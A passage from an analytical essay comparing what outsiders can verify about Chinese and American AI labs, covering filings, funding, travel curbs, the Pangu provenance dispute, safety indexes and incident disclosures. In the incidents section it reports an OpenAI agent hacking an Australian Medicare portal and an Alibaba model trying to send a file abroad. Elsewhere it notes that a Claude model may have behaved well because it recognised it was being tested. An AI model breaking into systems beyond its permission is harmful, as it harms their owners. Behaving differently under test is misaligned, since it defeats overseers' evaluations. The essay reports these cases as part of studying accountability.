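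Author lists can also overstate the size of a lab's staff. In March 2025 The Decoder put DeepSeek's workforce at about 130, fewer than the 223 authors in the first study. If that figure was right, many of the authors must have been former employees, interns or outside collaborators.

### What the Hong Kong filings disclose

Two of DeepSeek's competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish prospectuses with audited accounts. Because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, these figures are much stronger evidence than a number in a technical report.

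| Company | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | $27.3 million | $329 million |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53.4 million | Not comparable; $465 million in the whole of 2024 |
| DeepSeek | No published accounts | No published accounts |

MiniMax's figures come from Caixin Global (2026) and Zhipu's from Caixin Global (2025), which blamed Zhipu's loss on development costs, especially computing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Zhipu spent $227.5 million on research and development in those six months, up from $122.5 million a year earlier. That is about 41 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for training V3. The comparison gives an idea of how much a Chinese lab spends beyond its final training runs, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was more efficient, because Zhipu's figure also covers salaries, experiments and other models.

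MiniMax's operating expenses in 2024 were only about $290 million, so a large part of its $465 million net loss must have come from accounting items outside its normal operations. A reader who took the loss as the cost of building models would greatly overstate that cost.

The prospectuses also contain clues about chips. MiniMax calls its approach "light-asset", meaning it rents computing power rather than owning machines. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that five of the suppliers in MiniMax's prospectus were Chinese, two were based in Singapore and one was incorporated in both countries. Renting through Singapore could explain how MiniMax got access to the Blackwell chips that DePue later detected behind its M3 model. But the prospectus identifies the suppliers only by letters, so outsiders can't check who owns them or where their servers are.

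Listed companies must keep reporting their results, though less often in Hong Kong than in the United States. Hong Kong requires only half-year and full-year results, as Asia Tech Review explains. MiniMax's revenue was $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, slightly less than Zhipu's.

### DeepSeek's owners

DeepSeek has no such duty. In February 2025 it calculated that R1's paid interface could bring in $562,027 on an average day, but it chose which figures to publish, and the figures were unaudited. Outsiders have learned more about its owners, from investors and the company register.

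Early reports about DeepSeek's first funding round were partly wrong, or the plans changed. In May 2026, TMTPost described a 70-billion-yuan round with a state-backed semiconductor fund, Alibaba and Tencent as lead participants. When the round closed in June, a source told Jiang that it had raised about 50 billion yuan. Liang was the largest backer, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money. People describing a deal still under negotiation may accurately report what they expect, but the terms can change, so their figures are less reliable than those given after the signing.

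Outsiders can partly check the reported price of the second round against the company registry. IT之家 found in November that DeepSeek's registered capital had risen from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan, which means the new capital is 17.4 percent of the company. Unnamed people close to the deal valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan after the round, which would make that share worth 107 billion. They said the round raised between 100 and 105.5 billion, which is close to that figure, though the registry can't confirm the valuation itself.

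### Passports and travel approvals

In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. The story cited three unnamed sources, according to Firstpost. The Decoder noted that no one had confirmed whether DeepSeek or the government had ordered the restrictions, or how many people they affected. An employee who had handed in a passport would know firsthand that the company had taken it, but might know the reason only from a manager.

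Other reporters later found the same practice at more companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, as Fortune (2026) summarised. According to Information Age, Bloomberg's sources did not specify how many people this covered, and neither company responded to a request for comment. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers sometimes presented the restrictions as company policy and sometimes as a government instruction, which could explain why the first reporters couldn't tell who had given the order.

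The government then published a rule that, from 15 September 2026, lets it stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to 第一财经. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) described the rule more broadly, as covering anyone who might endanger that security. The published summary doesn't show that an engineer who has broken no rule needs permission for a holiday abroad. The evidence for that requirement still comes from unnamed people, as does Bloomberg's later report that some executives' spouses and children need approval too.

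There is good evidence of travel restrictions at DeepSeek, because two newsrooms reported them more than a year apart. The number of employees affected is unknown.

### The model that Huawei's chips reportedly delayed

A Financial Times story from August 2025 is harder to confirm. Olcott and Wu (2025), in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, cited three people familiar with the matter, who said the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's release. They said persistent technical problems had disrupted the training of its successor, R2, and that DeepSeek then used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for running the model. Olcott and Wu also reported that these problems were the main reason for R2's delay.

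Many outlets repeated the story, including The Decoder in *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, but their articles don't count as further evidence because they relied on the same three people. The sources' jobs matter more, and "familiar with the matter" could describe either a Huawei engineer sent to help DeepSeek or a DeepSeek manager. The engineer could have watched a training run fail but might have had to guess why DeepSeek postponed the release. The manager would have known the reason but could also have used Huawei as a convenient excuse.

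Later evidence supports part of the account. DePue found that V4 had started on Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei chips were handling live traffic. This matches the division of work the three people described. The evidence doesn't confirm the failed run, because DeepSeek published no weights from it to examine.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Huawei also builds language models, called Pangu. On 30 June 2025 it released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained on its own chips. Four days later, someone using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, a site for sharing code, alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

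Alibaba had published Qwen's weights for others to build on, so using them would not necessarily have been improper. The allegation mattered because Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch. If Huawei had started with Qwen's weights, Pangu would be much weaker evidence that Chinese chips can handle all of pretraining.

HonestAGI compared how the weights were distributed in each layer of the two models. Zhang (2025) reported that the patterns had a correlation of 0.927 for the attention parameters, which control how a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the patterns rose and fell exactly together. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), HonestAGI's paper, describes a similar match in another part of the network and attributes it to "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into one with many experts and continues training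 it.

The resemblance deserved an explanation, but the argument has gaps. HonestAGI compared two Qwen models to show how much models normally differ in that other part of the network, but a single pair can't establish what is normal. Pangu also divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, which HonestAGI explained by guessing that Huawei had replaced the affected weights with random numbers. HonestAGI then used Huawei's claim of 13 trillion training tokens as evidence that long training doesn't erase a model's origins, which assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. DePue's bit-for-bit matches for V4-Flash were far more specific evidence.

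HonestAGI also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. This shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but not that it copied the model's weights, which are stored in separate files. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had followed the rules for using open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). It also denied making its model by further training another manufacturer's (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in an internet archive.

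A long anonymous letter, *盘古之殇* (2025), was circulating online by 6 July. Its author claimed to work on the Pangu team and tried to prove it with details such as managers' names, internal team names and a Saturday tea break with crayfish. Colleagues could recognise these details, so they are reasonable evidence that the author knew the workplace, but they don't show that the author knew where the weights came from.

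The letter's author alleged that another team at Huawei had made an earlier 135-billion-parameter model by adding layers to Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B and continuing its training. An insider could know this from internal analysis, which the author mentioned but did not publish. The allegation concerns a different pair of models from the one HonestAGI compared, so proof of either allegation would not prove the other.

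The July 2025 exchange established only that Huawei had reused some of Qwen's code. Huawei could have answered the main allegation by letting an independent examiner see saved versions of its model from early in training. If the model had started from random numbers, the earliest versions should not resemble Qwen.

### Government customers, investors and control

Procurement records show that DeepSeek's models spread quickly through Chinese institutions. *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese news from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, mentions at least 196 government and enterprise projects involving DeepSeek in the first half of 2025. The figure combines public bodies with businesses, so it doesn't show how many projects were for the state, or for the police or military in particular.

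The first thing to check in a contract for an army unit to install DeepSeek is the supplier. If DeepSeek was the supplier, or its engineers adapted the model for the army, the contract would be evidence of direct assistance. The installation alone doesn't show that the company helped, because the open licence permits it and DeepSeek earns nothing from it, as ChinaTalk points out. DeepSeek may not even have known about the installation if an unrelated software company did the work.

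The State Department official who spoke to Reuters about DeepSeek's chips in June 2025 also alleged that the company was aiding China's military. Records of other people using DeepSeek's models aren't enough to support this allegation, because it concerns the company's own conduct.

In March 2025 OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" while urging the US government to ban its models, according to ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*. OpenAI was a competitor that stood to gain from a ban, and DeepSeek's known funding at the time came from High-Flyer. State investors came in later. Fan and Li name a national AI investment fund among the backers of the first round in 2026, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that powerful state-backed institutions had joined the second. The company registry later confirmed that state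 telecommunications firms had taken part.

China Mobile, whose login system researchers found in the code of DeepSeek's website in 2025, is an indirect investor in DeepSeek. Its investment arm holds 7.65 percent of the partnership that joined the second funding round. If that partnership took up all the new capital, China Mobile indirectly owns about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. That stake is too small to control the company, of which Liang holds about 67 percent, directly and indirectly. The investment also doesn't show that China Mobile received users' data in 2025.

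Share registers miss some of the state's influence. The Information reported in March 2025 that the authorities were vetting potential investors in DeepSeek. Digital Today notes that Liang met President Xi Jinping at a televised event in February 2025. The meeting shows that the leadership considers him important, but not that it directs his research.

### Why so few insiders speak openly

Foreign news organisations have limited means of investigating these questions inside China. In 2020 the government expelled most of the American reporters working there for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Chinese citizens can work as assistants to foreign news organisations, but the government doesn't accredit them as reporters.

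The risks are greater for sources. China's revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, even if they are not classified. An engineer may not be able to tell whether this includes the number of chips in a cluster. The Next Web reports that employers justified collecting employees' passports by saying their work might involve state or commercial secrets. Staff who hear this also have a reason to avoid journalists.

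A reporter protecting an anonymous source often has to leave out the person's job, which is what readers most need to judge the story. An editor may know that a story's three sources all attended the same meeting, or that one of them saw a document, but can't always publish that.

Chinese reporters have better access to the labs but work under censorship. They can still cover some awkward subjects. According to Fan and Li, 第一财经 reported on Liang's alleged comments about Nvidia and China's lag while the transcript was still spreading. Military work is far more sensitive, so a lack of Chinese reports that a lab helped the army is very weak evidence that the lab didn't.

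## Comparing what can be learned about Chinese and American labs

Outsiders know far more about the internals of DeepSeek's models than those of Claude or GPT, but they know less about DeepSeek as a company than about Anthropic or OpenAI. The table gives the best available evidence on each question for each country.

| Question | Chinese labs | American labs | Where outsiders can check more |
|---|---|---|---|
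| Model design and weights | Downloads that anyone can open and measure | Company statements, or guesses from price and speed | China |
| Training compute | Operation counts from published sizes; the token counts rest on the lab's word | Rare company statements with no way to test them | China |
| Chips | Traces in weights, loan filings, unnamed officials | Announced contracts and securities filings | US for the total stock, China for a particular model |
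| Training data | Technical reports with amounts but few sources | The same, plus court records when someone sues | US |
| Political slant | Tests on weights and apps, and the written Chinese rules | Tests on apps and paid interfaces, and the labs' written guidelines | China |
| Safety tests | Outsiders' tests on downloaded weights | The labs' own reports, and tests by evaluators they admit | China for repeatable tests, US for the labs' own results |
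| Incidents | Mostly discoveries by outsiders | Company incident reports, and accounts from victims | US |
| User data | Recorded phone traffic, answers to foreign regulators | The same, plus American courts and agencies | US |
| Finances | Audited accounts of listed labs; none for DeepSeek | Securities filings | US, narrowly |
| Internal dissent | Anonymous letters and sources | Former staff who give their names | US |
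| Dealings with government | Procurement notices, the company register | Contracts, announcements, lawsuits | US, with large gaps |

### Weights and what they allow

Several of the strongest findings about Chinese labs depended on published weights. Researchers could tell that R1's refusals came from the model itself because they ran it outside DeepSeek's software. A tester who gets a refusal from Claude through Anthropic's paid interface can't use this method to tell whether it came from the model or a filter. DePue found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, but he could not have searched Claude for traces of any chip. Perplexity retrained R1 to reveal information that the model contained but left out of its answers, which outsiders can't do with Claude.

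American labs sometimes give an evaluator special access. In its capability tests, the government evaluator CAISI used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the outer filters off. But the company decides who gets this access, and a sceptic can't repeat the test, whereas anyone with enough hardware can repeat a test on GLM-5.2.

Chinese and American labs both have open and closed models. For example, Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, while OpenAI has published those of gpt-oss. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on a widely used capability index were all closed and the next four were open. Outsiders have to query Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service, just as they have to query Claude through a hosted service, but Alibaba tells them less about how its model works than Anthropic does.

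### Training compute and Anthropic's correction

DeepSeek published V3's GPU-hours, which outsiders could compare with the model's size and the chips' speed. Anthropic and OpenAI rarely publish such figures, so researchers guess a closed model's size from its price and speed, then put the guess into the usual formula for training compute.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed in December 2026 that these public estimates had typically been too high. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many had taken considerably fewer.

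One outside forecaster revised his numbers within a day. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that the statement was bad news for treaties that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied with a new estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. He now guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion. The formula gives:

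old estimate: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations

new estimate: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so an Opus 4 model would have needed 7.5 times as many under the new estimate, down from 31 times under the old one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Opus estimate, because DeepSeek published V4-Pro's active parameter and training token counts, while Anthropic published neither for Opus.

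Nesov's new numbers are still guesses that he adjusted to fit one sentence from Anthropic. The company gave no figure for any single model, and Nesov pointed out that the word "most" means its largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more. The statement covers models released in 2026, so it doesn't show that anyone overestimated the cost of the American models that people compared with V3 and R1 in January 2025.

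Nobody outside Anthropic can check the statement, and the company has a stake in the subject. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for their safety duties at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The disclosure supports Anthropic's argument that the current threshold misses important models. But by admitting that many of its own models fall below that threshold, Anthropic also invites stricter rules for itself, which makes the statement more believable. V4-Pro's pretraining would fall just below even the 10²⁵ threshold.

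Kaplan also published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023, which labs rarely share. According to 机器之心, the loss (lower is better) fell from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best released model, and 0.225 for a model Anthropic was using only internally in November. Outsiders can't reproduce these values without the models and the test text. Anyone can measure the loss of DeepSeek's V3 base model on any text, because DeepSeek published the model.

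The same charts showed three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. Outsiders know how strong these models were only because Anthropic disclosed it. They have no comparable chart for DeepSeek or Moonshot, so they can't tell how far ahead those labs' internal models are of their released ones.

### Chips and training data

An American lab can buy Nvidia's best chips legally and has little reason to hide its suppliers. Its contracts often appear in announcements or in one party's filings. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. From public information like this, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably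 use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Outsiders can't total Moonshot's chips from its contracts, because the known contracts come from a few filings that Moonshot disputes.

An outsider can't learn from that which chips trained a particular Claude model. DePue's analysis gives better evidence about which chips trained Kimi K3 than anyone has for Claude Fable 5.2, apart from Anthropic's own word.

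Labs in both countries say little about their training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases, and none included the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The Swiss project behind Apertus showed that fuller disclosure is possible by publishing its data and training code as well as the weights.

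American courts can force labs to reveal some of what they don't disclose. Authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, and in June 2025 a federal judge found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It had also bought and scanned printed books. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) notes that Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. Elon Musk's admission about xAI's distillation also came in court.

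A plaintiff would find it much harder to get such evidence from DeepSeek. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. This is one reason the argument over whether Chinese labs distilled American models still depends on American companies' private logs and the style of Kimi K3's prose, whereas Musk answered the question about distillation at xAI under oath. Even in the United States, lawsuits are an incomplete source, because the parties dispute only some facts and a settlement can end the case before all the facts come out.

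### Political slant and safety tests

Testers can ask Claude and DeepSeek the same questions and compare the answers, as several studies of censorship have done. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades labs twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing both its guidelines for Claude's behaviour and the standing instructions it gives the model. Researchers can also compare what Claude does with those documents, and what Chinese models do with the Chinese government's published rules. Neither the documents nor the rules show how a lab applied them in training.

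American labs publish more of their own safety tests than Chinese labs do. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index because it runs a broad set of tests and works with outside evaluators. Kaplan's article reported an automated audit that scored four Claude models for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested. It might have behaved well for that reason.

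Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that caveat, which counted against its own argument. But outsiders still can't rerun the audit while suppressing the model's ability to recognize tests, which researchers could at least attempt on a model whose weights they have.

Some American disclosures include too little detail to interpret. Anthropic published a staff survey on how much its Mythos model had increased productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. A Chinese lab that publishes no such survey avoids this criticism, but outsiders learn nothing from the absence of one.

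### Incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI began using a new disclosure framework to report cases of its agents misbehaving, starting with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, bringing the published total to 19. OpenAI rated two of those four as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

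One victim was the Australian government. In June an OpenAI agent hacked a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

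An outsider who counted OpenAI's incidents in July would have missed the Medicare breach, even if the company's published list was honest. The later evidence is unusually good because a second party had its own records, which is not the case for incidents that stay inside a lab's own computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to reconstruct who knew what and when, and found delays in Canberra too.

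Foreigners have mostly learned of incidents at Chinese labs from third parties. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database, and Cohere reported the Alibaba model that tried to send a file to Beijing. A company that doesn't look for misbehavior will count no cases, so OpenAI's 19 cases don't show that its agents misbehave more often than DeepSeek's. OpenAI watches its agents, runs a great many of them and has chosen to publish what it finds.

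The Medicare case is also not closely comparable to DeepSeek's database, because OpenAI's agent broke into someone else's server, while DeepSeek left its own users' chats open to strangers.

### User data

A researcher can install ChatGPT and DeepSeek on the same phone and record the traffic from both. The researcher learns equally little from either recording about what happens to the data after it arrives, so the two cases differ in who can ask the companies further questions.

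In May 2025, during the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order gave the public some information about how long OpenAI could keep conversations, and it showed that American users' data is subject to their own country's courts.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The companies must normally comply, but the documents go to the agency, and the public may see little of them unless the commission brings a case.

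Regulators outside China and the United States can question both countries' labs, and what they learn can depend more on a company's willingness to answer than on its nationality. OpenAI made changes to satisfy Italy's data protection authority. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it but cooperated with South Korea's privacy commission.

### Accounts and named critics

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. As with MiniMax, the net loss is a poor guide to the cost of building models, but the filing has enough detail to show why.

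Zhipu's and MiniMax's Hong Kong filings are evidence of similar quality, though they come out less often. Alibaba also files annual reports in the United States, where its shares trade, but its accounts cover a huge retail and cloud business and don't show the cost of Qwen separately. DeepSeek publishes no accounts. How much a lab discloses about its finances depends more on whether it has sold securities to the public than on its country, since private American companies can keep their accounts secret too.

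Dissent is easier to study in the United States. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and criticised the company's approach to safety under his own name. Reporters could ask him what he had seen, and OpenAI could respond to him. The 2025 letter about Huawei's Pangu models was anonymous, so nobody could question its writer in public.

A named critic can still be mistaken or hold a grudge, and American companies also try to silence people. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no published whistleblower policy at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu.

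### What each government knows

Chinese regulators can learn far more about a lab than it tells the public. They can obtain the results of the required security assessment, and if inspectors ask, Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. They could therefore ask DeepSeek whether it trained a model on Claude's answers.

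The authorities publish the names of registered services but not the assessments. Outsiders don't know how often inspectors use Article 19 or whether they check the replies. The required tests also focus on what a chatbot says, so a regulator with all the paperwork might still know little about how well GLM-5.3 can attack a network.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu some credit for operating under these rules, but objected that leaving everything to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" towards the most extreme dangers. None of the three had published a full safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

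Five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published such frameworks, and the institute noted that the companies updated them as American and European legal deadlines approached. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. This requirement applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including a Chinese one. However, DeepSeek's answer to the Italian authority suggests enforcement could be difficult.

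A published framework also lets outsiders see when a lab breaks a commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. DeepSeek never published a commitment that outsiders could check, so a critic who counts broken commitments will find more of them in the United States.

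The US government also withholds information. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Much like outsiders in China, American outsiders know that officials test the models but not what the officials found.

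Military work is more visible in the United States because the labs advertise it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military use and now seek defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute. Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu deny American allegations of military ties. An American lab's announcement is good evidence that it works with the armed forces but gives little information about how they use the model.

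Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". Based on ratings by its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026. It plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk assessors, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment, 机器之心 reports. If those evaluators can publish freely, they could check claims that neither model weights nor lawsuits would settle.

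### Two indexes that cover both countries

Two projects have tried to score Chinese and American labs on the same scale. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much a company discloses. The AI Safety Index measures how responsibly reviewers think a company behaves. The table combines the December 2025 Transparency Index with the Summer 2026 Safety Index.

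| Company | Transparency score out of 100 | Safety rank out of nine | Overall safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 41 | 3 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2 | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | F |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | Above F |
| Alibaba | 26 | 5 or 6 | Above F |
| Mistral (France) | 18 | 9 | F |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | F |
| Zhipu | Not scored | 5 or 6 | Above F |

The transparency scores come from Aigazine, a small news site, but they agree with the original study. The average, including the five companies not shown, is 40.69, the same figure that Wan and colleagues give.

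Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), by Wan and colleagues, scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four are about the resources behind a model, such as data and computing, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. The researchers asked each company to report on itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta did, but the researchers had to compile the reports for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI from public information. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score considerably higher, so DeepSeek might have gained points by taking part, although Anthropic beat the other large labs without writing its own report.

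The results offer little support for a simple contrast between countries. American companies scored only slightly higher than others, and their lead came mostly from questions about use, such as those on published usage policies. American scores ranged from 14 for xAI to 95 for IBM. DeepSeek scored three points below OpenAI, and judging a few questions differently could reverse their order.

The index also undervalues what DeepSeek does best. Publishing the weights earns one point out of 100, the same as publishing a model's water use. But outsiders can use weights to answer questions the company never addressed, whereas a water-use figure covers one fact and has to be taken on trust. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, draws the opposite lesson, that openness doesn't guarantee transparency. That point is also fair, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published the weights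 of the models in the study but averaged only 30 points because they disclosed so little else.

Between 2024 and 2025, the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40. Part of the drop may be due to the new edition, for which Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies with low scores. But they also found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also cover models that are now old, including R1, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

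For the safety index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports average scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind on a four-point scale, and warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

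Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether one harsh reviewer lowered DeepSeek's grade or all seven agreed. Only one of the seven, Yi Zeng, works in China. The reviewers also had more to read about companies that publish in English and answer surveys. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition.

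A missing safety framework is a failing, but the grade combines it with a lack of public information. If DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous abilities but tells only the government, the reviewers would probably give it nearly the same grade as if it ran no tests. The reviewers also found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' conduct, so a well-written framework doesn't prove good practice.

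### Black boxes, or the more open labs?

Outsiders can check much more about DeepSeek's models than about GPT-6.2 Astra. They have counted V3's parameters, measured its censorship, retrained R1 and identified the chip that produced V4's starting weights. Critics often describe Chinese labs as black boxes, but for DeepSeek this is mostly right only about its finances, its chip purchases and its relations with the state.

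The Chinese labs are open, as their admirers say, about their weights and, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, about training methods and GPU-hours. But outsiders can't tell from open weights where the training data came from or who received users' prompts. The labs can also become less open, as DeepSeek did about V4's training costs and Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. When a Chinese lab withholds a model's weights, outsiders lose their best evidence about it and have few court cases or named critics to rely on instead.

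People also examine some labs more closely than others, which distorts any comparison based on the number of problems found. Suppose two apps have 20 security flaws each, and any one team has a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw. If one team examines the first app, it will find about 2 flaws. If ten teams independently examine the second, together they will find 20 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 13. The second app would appear to have more than six times as many flaws as the first, though both have 20.

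Wiz, NowSecure, Feroot and others examined DeepSeek in early 2025, within weeks of its rise. American security firms and government agencies had commercial or political reasons to look for faults in a Chinese product, and open weights made the work easy. Neither NowSecure nor, later, CrowdStrike published a full comparison with Western products.

The bias is reversed for lawsuits, leaks and broken promises. American journalists, judges and former employees have produced a long record of Anthropic's and OpenAI's failings, partly because they don't risk prison by doing so. The record on Chinese labs is shorter, and much of it is in Chinese, which few foreign researchers read.

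Matched tests avoid most of this problem. Quelle and colleagues gave every model the same requests and found that GLM 5.2 behaved like Gemini, which tests of Chinese models alone could not have shown. South Korea's privacy commission had inspected American AI services before it investigated DeepSeek, so it could object to what DeepSeek did differently rather than to every transfer of data abroad.
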